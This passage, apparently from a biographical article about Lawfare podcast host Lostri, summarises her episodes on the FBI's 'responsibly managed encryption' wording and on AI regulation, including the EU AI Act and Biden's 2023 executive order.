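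Lostri noticed that CISA had recommended encryption without reservation, while the FBI had recommended "responsibly managed encryption". She said the phrase raised "a few flags" and asked her guests what it meant and whether it was possible. Susan Landau, a professor of cybersecurity at Tufts, took it as a euphemism for avoiding end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the receiver can read a message. If a phone company or another third party kept the keys, both investigators and hackers could get them.

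Landau drew a comparison with CALEA, a 1990s law that requires telephone companies to make wiretapping possible. Salt Typhoon had apparently reached the databases created under that law, which would have shown China whom the United States was watching. Rozenshtein, who had disagreed with Landau about encryption for years, accepted her reading of the FBI's phrase. He said investigators had also been more successful than he expected at getting into devices by exploiting software flaws. Lostri's question shows that she distrusted the FBI's wording, but it doesn't show how much access she thinks the police should have.

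### Artificial intelligence

Lostri hosted at least two episodes on AI regulation. In October 2023, *Comparing Approaches to AI Regulation with Arianna Evers and Itsiq Benizri* (Lostri, Evers and colleagues, 2023) compared the American and European approaches. Evers and Benizri, lawyers at WilmerHale who had written an article on the subject for Lawfare, also talked about advising clients while the rules were still changing. Benizri returned in February 2024, after EU countries had agreed on the technical text of the AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence. *Itsiq Benizri on the EU AI Act* (Lostri, Benizri and Patja, 2024) covered how national politics had shaped the text, how businesses and governments could prepare, and whether other countries would copy it.

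She was also a guest on Lawfare's *The “Regulatory Cage Match” Edition*, a Rational Security episode about Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The panel discussed whether the order was a responsible first step or might hold back American AI development.

Lostri has no known written statement of her own views on AI risk or governance. The closest is the introduction to the October 2023 episode, which mentions dangers ranging from a rogue AI to biased loan decisions and says that "the stakes require governments to step up and regulate the field". She may have written that sentence, but Lawfare's byline for the page also names both guests and the podcast's editor. Lawfare published summaries of all three AI episodes without transcripts, and none of the summaries attributes an opinion to her.
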